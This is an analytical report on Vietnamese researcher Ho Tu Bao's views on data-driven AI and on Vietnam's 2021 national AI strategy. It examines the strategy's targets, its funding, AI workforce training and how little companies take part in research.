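# Ho Tu Bao on Vietnam's National AI Strategy and What It Requires

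## Before the strategy: which AI Vietnam needed (2018)

Ho Tu Bao is a Vietnamese researcher in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computers find patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand. In 2018, before Vietnam had a national AI strategy, he argued that the country should build AI on its own public and business data and leave robots and self-driving cars for later. He was then on the editorial team for the strategy, which Vietnam's Prime Minister issued in January 2021 as Decision 127/QĐ-TTg. He has since spoken publicly about the people and research institutions the strategy depends on.

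He earned his first degree in applied mathematics in Hanoi in 1978 and became a researcher at the Institute of Information Technology there a year later, according to his curriculum vitae on Vietnam Science. He received his master's degree in 1984 and his doctorate in 1987, both from University Paris 6. In 1993 he moved to the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, where he headed the machine learning and data mining laboratory until 2018, according to the Goethe-Institut's *Professor Dr. Ho Tu Bao*. He became an emeritus professor there in April 2018, according to VNU International School's *Prof. DSc. Ho Tu Bao*, and then directed the data science laboratory of the Vietnam Institute for Advanced Study in Mathematics (VIASM) in Hanoi.

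Ho Tu Bao made the case for data within months of leaving the Japanese post, in an essay for general readers called *AI nào cho Việt Nam?* ("Which AI for Vietnam?"). VIASM's copy has no date and names no newspaper, but the essay almost certainly dates from the second half of 2018. In it he mentions that the robot Sophia had performed in Hanoi on "13 July just past", an appearance Minh Son (2018) covered for the news site VnExpress in *You are ‘halfway there,’ robot Sophia tells Vietnam*. He opens with some impatience that the whole country had talked for over a year about what the "fourth industrial revolution" was, and he wants to move on to what Vietnam should do about it.

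### From expert systems to machine learning

For a long time, Ho Tu Bao writes, the basic formula of the field was "AI = inference + knowledge". Inference is a program that holds general principles of logical argument, and knowledge is a store of facts and rules about a subject, in a form the program can use. He compares inference to a machine and knowledge to its fuel.

Expert systems, a main goal of AI in the 1970s, applied this formula to one narrow field at a time. A medical system would hold the rules good doctors use to diagnose, and apply them to a patient's symptoms to give advice. *OREST*, a 1989 paper by Ho Tu Bao, Phạm and colleagues, described a general inference program for building expert systems in different fields. Other people could attach knowledge bases to it, written as objects and if-then rules. Ho also wrote an introduction to the subject for the same journal issue,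 *Khái quát về trí tuệ nhân tạo và hệ chuyên gia* ("An overview of artificial intelligence and expert systems").

Ho Tu Bao recalls that more than thirty years earlier, AI researchers in Vietnam had tried to build an expert system for diagnosing disease. They hoped to make thousands of copies so that doctors in remote hospitals and health stations could examine and treat patients almost as well as the country's best doctors. The project failed, as expert systems did nearly everywhere. He does not name the people involved or describe how the project ended, but he says it failed mainly because it is very hard to get experts' knowledge out of their heads and into an explicit form that a computer can use.

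An expert system can use only knowledge that somebody has spelled out, he explains, and people can spell out only part of what they know. The larger part is experience and intuition, which they draw on when they make decisions. Those decisions leave traces in data. A hospital's electronic records, for example, hold a great deal of what its doctors know, even if no doctor ever wrote it down as a rule. Machine learning, he argues, gets round the limit of expert systems by discovering the hidden knowledge in such data and making it explicit.

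The last step is overstated. Some methods produce rules that a person can read, and researchers in data mining, Ho Tu Bao's own field, have long looked for such rules. But neural networks, which account for many of the recent successes, store what they learn as large arrays of numbers. They can predict well even when no one can tell from those numbers why they made a prediction. Such a network may still be useful to a clinic far from a specialist, though the doctor gets advice without any reasoning to check. Records also preserve doctors' habits and mistakes along with their skill, which the essay doesn't address.

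Even so, Ho did work on turning records into advice himself. VISTA's *Thông tin nhà nghiên cứu KH&CN* ("Researcher information"), a Vietnamese government database, lists a 2019 paper he wrote with Khanh Hung Hoang on learning and recommending treatments from electronic medical records. The old expert-system project had much the same aim but started from the doctors instead of the records.

Ho Tu Bao defines data science as the science of creating, managing, analysing and using data. It emerged as statistics and machine learning came together over roughly the previous two decades, and he counts it as part of AI in the broad sense. Data-driven AI is AI whose abilities come from machine learning on collected data. Most people outside the field knew AI by what it could do, such as translating a text or recognising a face, but he thought few of them realised that the breakthroughs came mainly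 from machine learning on data.

### Data before robots

By mid-2018 many countries had national AI strategies, including poorer ones such as Kenya and Tunisia. In the essay, Ho Tu Bao asks whether Vietnam needed one too, but he calls that a big question and sets it aside for the simpler one of which kinds of AI the country should want.

Ho Tu Bao thought that much of the Vietnamese public pictured AI as robots. The robot Sophia had just reinforced this idea by appearing on stage in a traditional long dress at an industry conference in Hanoi, with a message that, according to Minh Son's report, the country should push ahead with new technology. Ho Tu Bao writes that many people who worked in AI found Sophia's facial expressions rather good, but thought its speeches and answers used simple, ready-made techniques at the level of advertising and were not yet "real AI".

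He has more respect for robots and self-driving cars in general. They combine vision, planning, reasoning and learning, and he calls them the summit of AI in automatic systems. In his view, advanced industrial economies had good reason to make such machines a leading goal, but Vietnam needed AI tied to its own development goals. He lists AI for effective e-government, farming, tourism, safer and faster transport, and better health care. These deserved priority over intelligent automatic systems, which were "not yet pressing" for Vietnam.

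Two reasons support this ordering. The first is need, since the fields on the list mattered to a great many people. The second is that these fields already produced a lot of data, and machine learning can help wherever there are data to use. But the second reason does not distinguish farming from robots, because self-driving cars also learn from data (the essay describes their years of "learning" to drive in the desert). The case against robots therefore rests mainly on need and on a premise about the Vietnamese economy.

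That premise is that Vietnam had not yet made industry the centre of its development. The essay gives no figures for it, but the slides of a talk dated 31 October, *10 points to AI in Vietnam* (Ho, 2018), include a few. In them, Ho asks how the 70% of Vietnamese who live in the countryside, with over 43% of the country's labour, could contribute more than 18% of its gross domestic product. If 43% of workers produce 18% of output, their output per worker is about 0.42 times the national average and less than a third of that of the remaining workers. This is a strong argument for giving rural Vietnam a high priority.

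It is a weaker argument for the premise. By the same figures, some 82% of output came from industry and services, so the countryside could fairly be called the centre of the economy in 2018 only if the centre is where most people live, rather than where most of the value comes from. Manufacturing's share of the economy would not settle the matter alone either, because the usefulness of robots depends on how factories work. Ho Tu Bao remarks early in the essay that many branches of Vietnamese production were still at the level of earlier industrial revolutions. This supports his view better, since a factory that relies on cheap labour and simple machines has less use for an intelligent robot than one that has already automated most of its line.

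The conclusion also does not fully follow from the premise. Factories produce data too, on faults, stocks, energy use and the condition of machines, and software can learn from it without robots. By his own test of where AI can help, manufacturing belonged on the list, but it appears only in an example about the production decisions of small firms.

### The examples

The essay's first example is government paperwork. AI could organise the document stores of the central government, ministries and provinces, so that officials could quickly find every text related to an important decision or extract the provisions they need. Keyword search does part of this, but it misses documents that discuss the same matter in different words, so the task needs software that can process the meaning of Vietnamese text. Ho Tu Bao says Vietnam would have to do its own research on getting software to understand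 Vietnamese, while it could master many other techniques that already existed abroad. This looks like the most practical of his examples for a government to begin with, because the state already holds the texts.

For farming, Ho Tu Bao wants AI to assess domestic and foreign markets and estimate supply and demand for each kind of product. Vietnamese farmers have a saying about the problem he has in mind, that a good harvest brings a bad price and a good price comes with a bad harvest. In 2018, most people who talked about "smart farming" meant smart farms, and he adds the market to this. But growers act on forecasts, which changes the outcome. If every grower hears that pepper will be expensive next year and plants it, it will be cheap. He writes of using the estimates to plan production, which suggests that someone would have to coordinate the growers or at least tell them what the others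 are planting, but he doesn't say who.

The third example is a system that detects irregularities in public spending and the use of state property while they are still going on. Such a program would typically learn what normal payments look like for a given sort of office or purchase, and flag those that depart from the pattern. People would still have to look into each case, because an unusual payment may be proper. Detecting irregularities while they are going on is the harder requirement, because yearly accounts come too late. The system needs a steady flow of records from the offices it monitors, and some of them may prefer not to provide it.

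The last example is AI that helps small and medium-sized firms analyse their business when they plan and make decisions about production. The October slides divide this into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive analytics (working out what has happened, what is likely to happen and what to do about it), using data on customers, staff, sales, production and finance. The slides also include the question of how people in small firms would know how to use AI for this, which the essay does not address. A firm with a few dozen customers and no analyst has little data and nobody to analyse it. Unless firms pool data or buy a service from someone who has already worked with many similar businesses, this use of AI is likely to work for medium-sized firms well before it works for small ones.

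One slide adds a case from health care. It traces a patient's path through a hospital, from reception to the doctor, to the laboratory or X-ray department, then past the insurance desk and the cashier to the pharmacy. At the insurance desk, staff check the card, keep it, count, stamp and hand it back. Ho Tu Bao marks two places on the path with the word "WAIT" and asks whether AI could shorten the visit. It quite possibly could, by predicting how many patients will arrive and when. But a good part of the waiting seems to come from paperwork, and a shared electronic record with an automatic insurance check might remove much of that without any machine learning.

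That would hardly have troubled him, since one of his ten points reads "No digital infrastructure, no AI". In the essay he says the important thing in all his examples is to build and use national, local and enterprise databases, which he calls the essential digital infrastructure of AI for Vietnam. He had said something similar on 10 September 2018 to more than 200 researchers and students at the University of Science and Technology of Hanoi (USTH). According to the university's report, *Prof Ho Tu Bao shares about artificial intelligence and data science*, he told them that Vietnam's current goal was to build data infrastructure while training a qualified workforce, including an "elite" of experts.

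"Databases first" is arguably a dangerous slogan for a bureaucracy, because a ministry can spend years collecting records that nobody uses and report each new database as a success. Ho Tu Bao's examples offer some protection against this, since each starts from a job that somebody wants done, and the job determines which data are worth collecting. But he does not rank the examples, so a government that took his advice in 2018 would have known that it needed databases at every level, but not which to build first.

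### Money, sharing and privacy

Vietnam would also have had to fund the databases. Ho Tu Bao describes in some detail the French strategy, which set aside €1.5 billion over five years, with a provisional €700 million for research and €400 million for industrial projects. He offers no estimate for Vietnam and does not discuss whether the central budget, the provinces or private companies should pay for the databases. They would also cost money to maintain, because prices, land records and patient files go out of date and someone has to keep correcting them.

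The essay has just as little on who must share data with whom. The slides go a little further. They divide data into closed, shared and open, which roughly mean data that stay with their owner, data that certain bodies exchange, and data that anyone may use. They show databases of ministries, provinces and the private sector linked by common standards, and they include "legal infrastructure" in digital infrastructure, along with equipment, connections and people. They don't specify what the law should contain, but the spending and farming examples both depend on it, since a ministry or trading company that may keep its data closed will often have reasons to do so.

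The essay's most surprising omission is personal data. It uses hospital records, which are among the most sensitive records, to illustrate hidden knowledge, but it doesn't discuss consent, who may see a file or what happens after a leak. Ho Tu Bao knew the subject. VISTA's list of his publications includes several papers from 2010 onwards on mining data while preserving privacy, most of them with T. D. Luong, and a 2020 paper with Luong and D. H. Vu on secure multi-party computation. This technique lets several parties calculate a joint result, such as how often a drug harms patients across ten hospitals, without showing one another their records.

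Methods like these would have eased the conflict between sharing and secrecy in his plan, at least for statistics and some kinds of learning. They help much less with the other examples, because an inspector who wants to know why an office paid a particular bill has to see the bill, and a doctor needs the patient's actual file. In such cases, protection has to come from access rules and someone with the power to enforce them.

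## The 2021 strategy: its targets and how it was prepared

Ho Tu Bao soon had a chance to work on these questions as part of the government's planning. On 26 December 2019, the Government Office relayed Deputy Prime Minister Vũ Đức Đam's instruction that the Ministry of Science and Technology write a national AI strategy. The ministry gave the job to its Department of High Technology the following month. The department also wrote a background study, the ministry's *Analytical Report Towards a National Strategy of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which it completed in 2020. In mid-2020, Deputy Minister Bùi Thế Duy discussed the strategy with Ho Chi Minh City's leaders, according to Viet Nam News' *HCM City develops wide-ranging AI strategy* (2020). Đam signed the strategy for the Prime Minister on 26 January 2021 as Decision 127.

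The study's acknowledgements list a "Steering Committee" of eight people and an editorial team of seventeen, including Ho Tu Bao. The Vietnamese version, Bộ Khoa học và Công nghệ's *Báo cáo phân tích xây dựng Chiến lược trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2021), calls the smaller group the "Ban Soạn thảo" (drafting board), which is probably a better description of its work. In *Trí tuệ nhân tạo* ("Artificial intelligence"), a companion book to the strategy, Nguyễn, Nguyễn and colleagues (2021) name Bùi Thế Duy as head of the board and describe the editorial team as experts who helped the ministry prepare the study.

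Ho Tu Bao therefore contributed to the strategy as well as commenting on it. The first reference in the Ministry of Science and Technology's study is an earlier report for the ministry on AI activity and research in Vietnam, and he is the first of that report's six authors. But the study doesn't show which passages draw on the report or who wrote what, so its conclusions are the ministry's rather than any one team member's, even where they resemble his views. For example, the study recommends that the strategy focus on specialised AI systems based on data, much as he had argued in 2018, but by 2020 most of the field had also moved in that direction.

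### Strengths and weaknesses before the strategy

The Ministry of Science and Technology found that Vietnam had little open data and no national data strategy, and that different sectors had digitised their records at different speeds without connecting them. However, a government decree of April 2020 had set rules for state agencies to share digital data. A digital map of Vietnam, made by Vietnam National University, Hanoi and the postal company VNPost, had more than 22 million addresses, about 87% of the planned total.

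The study describes Vietnam's computing infrastructure for AI in harsher terms, as "almost negligible", but gives no figures for processors, storage or computing power. This makes it hard to tell how large a national computing centre would have to be.

Research was stronger. From 1996 to 2018, Vietnam produced 2,739 AI papers in Scopus, an index of scientific literature. It ranked fifth among the ten countries then in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), far behind Singapore, which produced 14,519. AI made up 5.3% of all Vietnamese papers, the highest share in the region, though a high share is easier to reach when the total is small. Annual output rose from 134 AI papers in 2010 to 525 in 2018. Vietnam ranked second in ASEAN for AI patent applications, with 372 filed worldwide. But none of the region's ten leading institutions for AI research and training was Vietnamese.

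The state had spent very little on AI research. From 2006 to 2020, three national research programmes gave 96 AI projects about 169 billion dong in total. The English text prints "169,215 billion VND" because the translator kept the Vietnamese decimal comma. Read as a thousands separator, that comma would make the total about an eighth of all state spending in 2019. At the exchange rate implied elsewhere in the study, 169 billion dong is roughly $7.3 million over fifteen years, or about $76,000 per project. That average would pay for a small team and some equipment, but hardly for a laboratory that could keep good people from leaving.

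Many Vietnamese AI researchers had left the country. The ministry counted more than 1,600 in fields related to AI, of whom about 700 worked in Vietnam. It put the number of experts in the country at about 300.

The study also gives figures for the AI staff of four large technology companies: FPT, CMC, Viettel and VNPT. Together they employed 26 people with doctorates, 49 with master's degrees and 540 engineers. The study's table lists 615 engineers, but that is the sum of all three groups. The companies reported needing 1,772 people at the time and 8,580 over the next five years. CMC, which then had 142 AI staff, accounts for 7,100 of the 8,580, so the five-year figure is better evidence of one company's ambitions than of what the Vietnamese economy would need.

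### The targets

The study sets out four possible visions for 2030. In one, Vietnam would be among the leading middle-income countries in training and fostering AI talent. The ministry preferred a more ambitious one, in which Vietnam would become a centre for AI innovation in the region and the world. The final decision keeps this vision and adds the following numerical targets, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's English translation, *The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence Research, Development and Application through 2030* (2021).

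| Target | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in ASEAN for AI research, development and application | Top 5 | Top 4 |
| Place in the world for the same | Top 60 | Top 50 |
| AI brands with a regional reputation | 5 | 10 |
| National centres for big data storage and high-performance computing | 1 | 3 |
| Open data sets that can be linked with one another | No target | 50 |
| National AI innovation centres | 2 | 3 |
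| Key AI research and training institutions, new or upgraded | 10 | No target |
| Institutions among ASEAN's leading 20 for AI research and training | No target | At least 1 |

Other goals have no numerical targets. By 2025, for example, Vietnam was to use AI widely in public administration to cut waiting times and costs, and by 2030 it was to teach workers basic skills in using AI.

The Ministry of Science and Technology's study had proposed numbers for several of these goals. It called for 500 AI specialists and 5,000 engineers by 2025, rising to 800 and 8,000 by 2030. Scientific papers and patents were to grow by 20% a year, or about sixfold in a decade. AI was to cut the time offices took to process paperwork by 20% and the public's waiting time by 10%. The decision left out these numbers and called for a high-quality workforce, a quick increase in papers and patents, and shorter processing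 and waiting times. It also lowered the target for brands from 20 "at the world-class level" to 10 with a regional reputation.

Neither document explains the changes. Ministries may have objected to targets they could not measure, since showing a 10% cut in waiting time requires knowing how long people waited before. But the targets for specialists and engineers would have been fairly easy to check, and they concerned the country's clearest weakness. Without them, the government could claim success in building its AI workforce almost regardless of what happened.

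### Rankings, money and responsibility

Neither the decision nor the original text, Bộ Khoa học và Công nghệ's *Chiến lược quốc gia về nghiên cứu, phát triển và ứng dụng* (2021), names the ranking to be used to judge whether Vietnam had reached the top 5 or the top 60. This matters because Vietnam's position depends on what is counted. Vietnam was already fifth in ASEAN by AI papers, so on that measure it had met the regional target for 2025 before the strategy began. By patent applications it was second, ahead of the target for 2030. But it was 70th of 194 countries in the 2019 AI ranking that the ministry's study cites, apparently the consultancy Oxford Insights' index of how ready governments are to use AI.

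The ministry's advisers knew that progress in AI could be measured in different ways. The companion book by Nguyễn and colleagues has a chapter on assessing progress, with separate parts on indices of government readiness and of AI development. A government can be ready for AI, with good laws and online services, even if the country does little AI research. Choosing an index in 2021 would have prevented officials from picking the most flattering one later.

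Decision 127 doesn't give a budget figure either. The money was to come from the state budget, companies, international donors and other lawful sources, and each ministry and province was to estimate its own needs. This is a common arrangement for a strategy that covers the whole government, but it committed nobody to spending a particular amount. Ho Tu Bao's 2018 essay also gave no budget figure.

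The decision is less vague about responsibility. The Ministry of Science and Technology was to coordinate the work, report to the Prime Minister every year and organise a review of the period to 2025. Seventeen ministries and other central bodies received tasks, and an appendix names lead agencies for five programmes, including the Ministry of Education and Training for skilled people and the Ministry of Science and Technology for open data sets. But the decision does not make a body answerable for each target. No one had to answer for the world ranking, for example, and it is hard to see who could have. The strategy that replaced Decision 127 in August 2026 was to set responsibilities, outputs and timelines for each task, according to Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam targets ASEAN AI hub status by 2030*.

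Of the strategy's targets, the one for three computing centres comes closest to having organisations responsible for it. The decision required the Ministry of National Defence, the Ministry of Public Security and the Vietnam Academy of Science and Technology to build one each, but does not specify which would be ready by 2025. It also calls for a network in which the country's centres share data and computing capacity, but the army and the police have good reasons to keep outsiders off their machines. If they did, university researchers and small companies might have only the Academy's centre to use.

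Many bodies share the work of providing the 50 open data sets. The ministries for industry, agriculture and health must each collect, standardise and share open data sets in their own fields, and the Ministry of Information and Communications must list the databases that public bodies have to share. No body is assigned a share of the 50, so each could reasonably expect the others to supply most of them.

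### What Ho Tu Bao said about the goals

Ho Tu Bao spoke about the strategy at an online discussion on 22 July, almost certainly in 2021. It was the second event in a series by the Ministry of Science and Technology to promote the strategy. Bavutex, a website under the government domain of Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province, reposted VnExpress's account of the discussion.

He explained there that Vietnam had written the strategy because AI had developed quickly over roughly the previous ten years and was useful in many areas of life. He expected AI, together with other digital technologies, to let the country carry out its digital transformation. He repeated the view behind his 2018 essay, that AI can help wherever there are data. He focused mostly on training, which he wanted for the many people who would use AI as well as the few who would build it. This fits the decision's goal of giving workers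 basic skills, although he emphasized university students.

The account includes no comments from Ho Tu Bao on the rankings, the brands or the number of centres. According to VnExpress, the speakers agreed that the strategy's success depended on applying it in different fields and on training an elite able to develop new algorithms. These conditions do not settle whether a place in the world's top 50 was a sensible aim.

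Ho Tu Bao does not appear to have published an assessment of the individual targets, and his later slides on teaching, *Dạy AI* ("Teaching AI", 2024), do not discuss them. This is understandable, since he helped to prepare the document, but it leaves his views on individual targets unknown. They cannot be inferred from his listing as an editor or from the differences between some targets and his essay.

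### The decision beside the 2018 essay

The following comparison is this report's, not Ho Tu Bao's. Both the essay and the decision treat data as important. The decision has a separate section on data and computing infrastructure, and calls for AI products based on data and knowledge particular to Vietnam. Unlike the essay, it also calls for rules that ensure people who share data benefit from it, and requires access controls to prevent leaks of personal data.

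Ho Tu Bao had called national, local and enterprise databases the essential infrastructure, which suggests measuring them early, but the strategy sets a target for the number of open data sets only for 2030. Work could start earlier, since the appendix schedules the open data programme for 2020 to 2030, but there was no numerical target for the halfway point. The study had also proposed that every state management agency should have connected, shared and open databases. This was the draft objective closest to his essay, and it is missing from the final targets.

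A count of open data sets would be a poor measure of his plan. Fifty small, linkable files that nobody updates could meet the target. Some of his best examples, such as monitoring public spending and learning from hospital records, also need data that should never be open to everyone. They depend on whether one public body can get data from another under proper safeguards, and the decision has no target for that.

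The texts differ most clearly on robots, which Ho Tu Bao had wanted to leave for later. The decision's research tasks include robots and self-driving vehicles alongside language processing, computer vision and data-based AI. (The English translation has "self-propelled vehicles", but "phrase "phương tiện tự hành" in Bộ Khoa học và Công nghệ's Vietnamese text means self-driving vehicles.) Under a condition attached to the list, work should go to fields where data and technology are ready and there is domestic demand. A strict official could use this condition to put robots last, but the text doesn't require it.

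Companies may be part of the reason. The ministry's study mentions that FPT, one of the country's largest technology firms, was developing self-driving technology and had demonstrated it in October 2019. Calling that work premature would have been hard to reconcile with the strategy's aim of having well-known Vietnamese AI brands.

The decision also leaves out some of his examples of useful AI. The ministries' tasks cover government paperwork, health care, transport and tourism. For farming, the Ministry of Science and Technology's text lists automation, higher yields, traceable origins and clean food, but not the market estimates he had wanted. The decision includes fraud detection for banks but not for public spending, and it has no task specifically for small firms. It does include AI in factories, which his essay had mostly left out.

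## People and research institutions: what Ho Tu Bao says is missing

The online discussion of 22 July, where Ho Tu Bao spoke mostly about training, took place in 2021 and was titled "Developing human resources in the field of AI", according to VinBigdata's *Prof. Vu Ha Van shares his perspective on nurturing AI talents*.

### Builders and users

Ho Tu Bao wanted training for both builders and users of AI. In VnExpress's account on Bavutex, he put builders at 6% and users at 94%. He counted ordinary citizens and small firms among the users, who would have to learn enough to understand AI before they used it.

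For the users, he wanted an "introduction to AI" in every university degree, to teach statistical thinking and how to work with numbers and data. The emphasis on statistics makes sense. Suppose a program for detecting a disease gives the right answer for 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people, and one person in a hundred has the disease. Out of 1,000 people, it will flag 9 of the 10 who are sick, but also 99 of the 990 who are healthy, so only about 8% of the people it flags are sick. A nurse needs some statistics to understand this, but doesn't need to know how to build the program.

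To train people who build AI, Ho Tu Bao thought universities should stop treating it as one subject inside their information technology departments. He wanted many bachelor's and master's programmes in AI and data science, closely linked to foundation subjects such as statistics and algebra.

The 6% and 94% figures are weaker evidence than they seem. In his 2024 slides about teaching AI, Ho Tu Bao credits them to the consultancy PwC's analysis of data from Burning Glass Technologies, dated January 2017. Burning Glass was an American company that collected online job advertisements, so the figures probably describe vacancies in the United States rather than workers in Vietnam.

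It would also make a poor planning figure. Vietnam had about 2.07 million students in 2024, and 6% of them would be about 124,000 builders, while the ministry's study had proposed 5,500 AI specialists and engineers by 2025. If users include ordinary citizens, they outnumber builders by much more than 94 to 6. But his argument only requires that users greatly outnumber builders, which hardly anyone would dispute.

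### The 30% estimate

Vu Ha Van, a mathematician and the scientific director of VinBigdata, the big data institute of the Vietnamese conglomerate Vingroup, gave another much-quoted figure at the event. VnExpress reports him as saying that only 30% of IT graduates can do AI-related work and that the rest need more training. VinBigdata quotes him as saying that only 30% "are able to work immediately", which seems to refer to IT jobs in general. Neither account mentions a survey, a sample or a year, so the figure is best read as an experienced employer's impression.

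He was also presenting his institute's training programme for AI engineers, which gave him a reason to stress the shortcomings of universities. The programme received 1,000 applications in its first two years. Of the applicants, 55% had won national or international awards and 72% had already worked for technology organisations. He said that Vingroup could retain more than 90% of the good students who took part, at two to three times a new graduate's pay. This is a good result, but it is little help in working out how to train the 70% of graduates he was worried about, since few of them have won awards.

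His explanation is that students seldom work on large projects and have little access to real data and computing power. If he is right, a university that opens an AI degree without these things will produce graduates with the same lack of practical experience. Ho Tu Bao's call for more degrees therefore depends partly on his earlier call for national databases, because students need realistic data to practise on.

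Although the two men seem to disagree about how many people should study AI, an introductory course in statistical thinking and data for all students is compatible with Vu's view. Vu said it was "not a positive sign if everyone learns AI" and that the country needed only a few elite specialists, but he was talking about the people who build products. He thought a product team needs one or two AI experts and the others can be skilled computer engineers. He also expected data science to matter in nearly every part of life.

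They differ more on specialised degrees. If Vu's description of a product team is right, Vietnam needed better computing degrees more than it needed many new AI degrees. Student demand was also uncertain. Nguyễn Thanh Tùng of Thuyloi University said at the same event that his university had opened a specialisation in AI and data science in 2020, but had trouble filling it because many parents and students did not understand the field.

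### The 2024 plan for teaching AI

Ho Tu Bao returned to the subject in a 2024 talk at VIASM on why and how to change the teaching of AI. His main reason was that AI had become a tool to support everyone's mental work. He also showed a forecast of a $1.8 trillion AI market in 2030, divided into hardware, data and platforms, and applications and services. He asked which part Vietnamese training was aimed at, and placed the universities that train AI builders and those that train AI users at different points in this market.

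The slides set out four kinds of university teaching:

- a full bachelor's degree in AI
- basic AI within IT degrees
- an introduction to AI for students of other subjects
- a bachelor's degree in business analytics, for economics and business students

This is more practical than the 2021 proposal because it gives universities without AI specialists a role. It also accounts for people between builders and users, such as business analysts, who may never design a learning algorithm but have to choose data, question forecasts and explain them to managers.

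The slides include a curriculum framework with seven groups of courses. Students would take mathematics (linear algebra, optimisation, discrete mathematics, probability and statistics) and computing (including databases, security and programming) alongside basic AI. Later courses cover advanced machine learning, generative AI and computing methods for very large data sets. A group on AI and society covers ethics and data privacy, the subject missing from his 2018 essay. The framework also includes general courses such as philosophy and English.

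The introduction to AI for students of other subjects would probably be the hardest part to deliver. Ho Tu Bao counts 308 universities in Vietnam, of which 108 teach IT, though he adds "~160?" beside the second number. So roughly half to two-thirds of universities have no IT programme, and these probably have few people who could teach an AI course. He asks whether specialised universities for transport, construction or medicine need to teach AI, and his proposal to include AI in every degree implies that they do. The slides give no teaching hours, costs or number of lecturers.

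Online teaching is one way to ease the shortage. Vietnam National University, Hanoi planned an online introduction to digital technology and AI for all its regular students from the 2025 intake, according to AMSLab's *Đưa AI trở thành môn bắt buộc* ("Making AI a compulsory subject"). Ho Tu Bao had proposed something similar in 2021, although nothing shows that the university acted on his advice. The course covers digital thinking and common AI tools, whereas he had put statistics and data first. Lessons on particular tools go out of date quickly.

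### Research without companies

Graduates also need somewhere to use what they have learned. Ho Tu Bao wrote about this before the strategy existed, in *Đổi mới để khoa học và công nghệ là then chốt* ("Reform to make science and technology pivotal"), a 2016 paper in the journal of Vietnam National University, Hanoi. The paper covers all of Vietnamese science, not just AI, and its main criticism is that companies take almost no part in that science.

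He distinguishes three types of research. Basic research seeks new scientific knowledge, with or without a use in mind, applied research seeks solutions to practical problems, and development research seeks the knowledge needed to make particular products. In countries with strong science, he argues, universities, research institutes and companies each do a recognisable share of this work. Vietnam had universities and public institutes, but so little company research that he wondered whether to call the whole system "academic" science.

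The evidence comes mostly from a doctoral thesis by Hoàng Văn Tuyên. In 2012, the 1,090 Vietnamese companies that reported spending on science and technology spent a total of 5,439 billion dong. Ho Tu Bao says this would have paid for about ten kilometres of an expressway near Ho Chi Minh City. In a separate sample of 8,010 companies, more than 90% neither improved their existing technology nor did any research, and only 1% did both.

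His explanation is largely about competition. Small firms could not compete fairly with large and state-owned ones, so they gained little from cutting costs through new technology. Large firms won national contracts easily and had no real need to win markets abroad. He adds that some companies did want research, but the results universities and institutes offered were not good enough, so the companies bought foreign products instead.

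If this is right, research policy can solve only part of the problem. A state firm with guaranteed contracts has little reason to use even an excellent laboratory. Ho Tu Bao suggests joint projects in which companies help choose the research question and share costs and equipment, and he wants the state to favour companies that seek such partnerships themselves. That would help firms that already want research. To create demand among the others, the government would have to make them compete, and the paper does not propose a way to do this.

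### Large national programmes

Ho Tu Bao also thought Vietnamese research was too scattered. He repeated a comparison of it to a jackfruit, whose many small spikes point in all directions, none more important than another. He wanted the state to choose a few problems of great national importance and organise large programmes to solve them. His examples included salt water entering the Mekong Delta and the release of floodwater from hydroelectric dams in central Vietnam, where scientists could calculate which option would do the least damage.

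Vietnam had done such things after the war against France, when the government started a ten-year programme to wipe out malaria in the North and put Professor Đặng Văn Ngữ in charge. Ho Tu Bao's modern example is the Japan Science and Technology Agency, which gives one or two respected scientists responsibility for a programme and lets them set its goals. The agency then openly invites research groups to apply, has experts choose among them, signs contracts and evaluates the results. All of this information is public.

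The openness matters a great deal because researchers in many places in Vietnam, he says, had to pass roughly 30% of their funding back to the body that approved the project. A large programme under one powerful scientist could make this worse, with more money to divide and fewer people to persuade. He also warns that many organisations were quick to propose big projects on whatever was in the news, and that few of the results were used. Publishing who got the money and who used the results would be a reasonable way to judge whether a programme should continue.

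The journal version makes the same basic argument as the copy on his Japanese university's website, but it is milder. In the website copy, he finds it very hard to see any strategic direction in the state's key programmes. In the journal, he says this problem seems to have eased in the programmes for 2016 to 2020.

### The 2025 lecture

Nine years later, he made the same complaint near the end of *AI và Con người* ("AI and people", 2025), a lecture that mostly introduces AI to a general audience. On one slide, which links to the 2016 paper, he writes that much Vietnamese research is still not tied to the country's major development needs and its "pains", and that Vietnam lacks large programmes. He then discusses the plan for carrying out Resolution 57, the Politburo's December 2024 resolution on science, technology, innovation and digital transformation. He argues that science alone is not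 enough and that research has to lead to products, services and ways of doing business.

He supports this with a slide headed "Numbers that speak", which lists 91,300 university lecturers, 743 professors, 5,629 associate professors and 23,776 holders of doctorates ("tiến sĩ") in Vietnam as of August 2024. He asks how many of them have any connection with production, but gives no answer.

The last category is probably lecturers with doctorates, since it comes at the end of a list about universities, but this isn't stated on the slide, which has no source. If it is, 26% of lecturers have a doctorate. The share rises to 33% if that category doesn't already include professors and associate professors. Neither figure shows how many lecturers do research, let alone research that a company could use.

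On the same slide, Ho Tu Bao compares 315 patents for Vietnam in 2023 with 134,734 for South Korea, "427 times" as many. Both numbers are real, but they count different things. The 315 are patents that Vietnam's intellectual property office granted to Vietnamese applicants, according to a government newspaper article on Bavutex. The Korean number comes from the Korean Intellectual Property Office's *Annual Report 2023* and includes 35,419 patents granted to foreigners.

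With foreigners left out, South Korea had 99,315 patents, about 315 times as many as Vietnam. With foreigners included, the ratio falls to about 37, because Vietnam granted 3,668 patents in total that year, according to Taiwan's patent office, TIPO. The ratio of 315 better measures what each country's own inventors achieved at home, and it supports his point nearly as well as 427. But it is unstable. Vietnamese applicants received only 153 patents in 2022, so the same calculation for that year gives about 648. Vietnamese inventiveness can't have doubled in a year, and part of the increase in patents may reflect how quickly the office processed applications.

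The lecture also has a table of how universities, institutes and companies divide their research. It doesn't name a country.

| | Basic | Applied | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and colleges | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| Research institutes | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| Companies | 6% | 20% | 74% |
| Overall | 14% | 23% | 63% |

The country is Japan. The 2016 paper gives the same figures, to one more decimal place, as shares of Japanese research spending in the 2005 financial year. The lecture's row for institutes is a simple average of the paper's rows for non-profit and public institutes. So the table covers spending, rather than people or projects, in a rich industrial country twenty years before the lecture.

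It still supports his argument about companies, perhaps better than he shows. The rows produce the overall figures only if companies did nearly four-fifths of the spending. In that case, Japan's universities and institutes together put over 40% of their money into basic research, compared with 14% for the country as a whole. A country with few company laboratories will therefore look too "academic" even if its universities behave exactly like Japanese ones. The remedy is more company research, which cutting basic research at universities would not provide.

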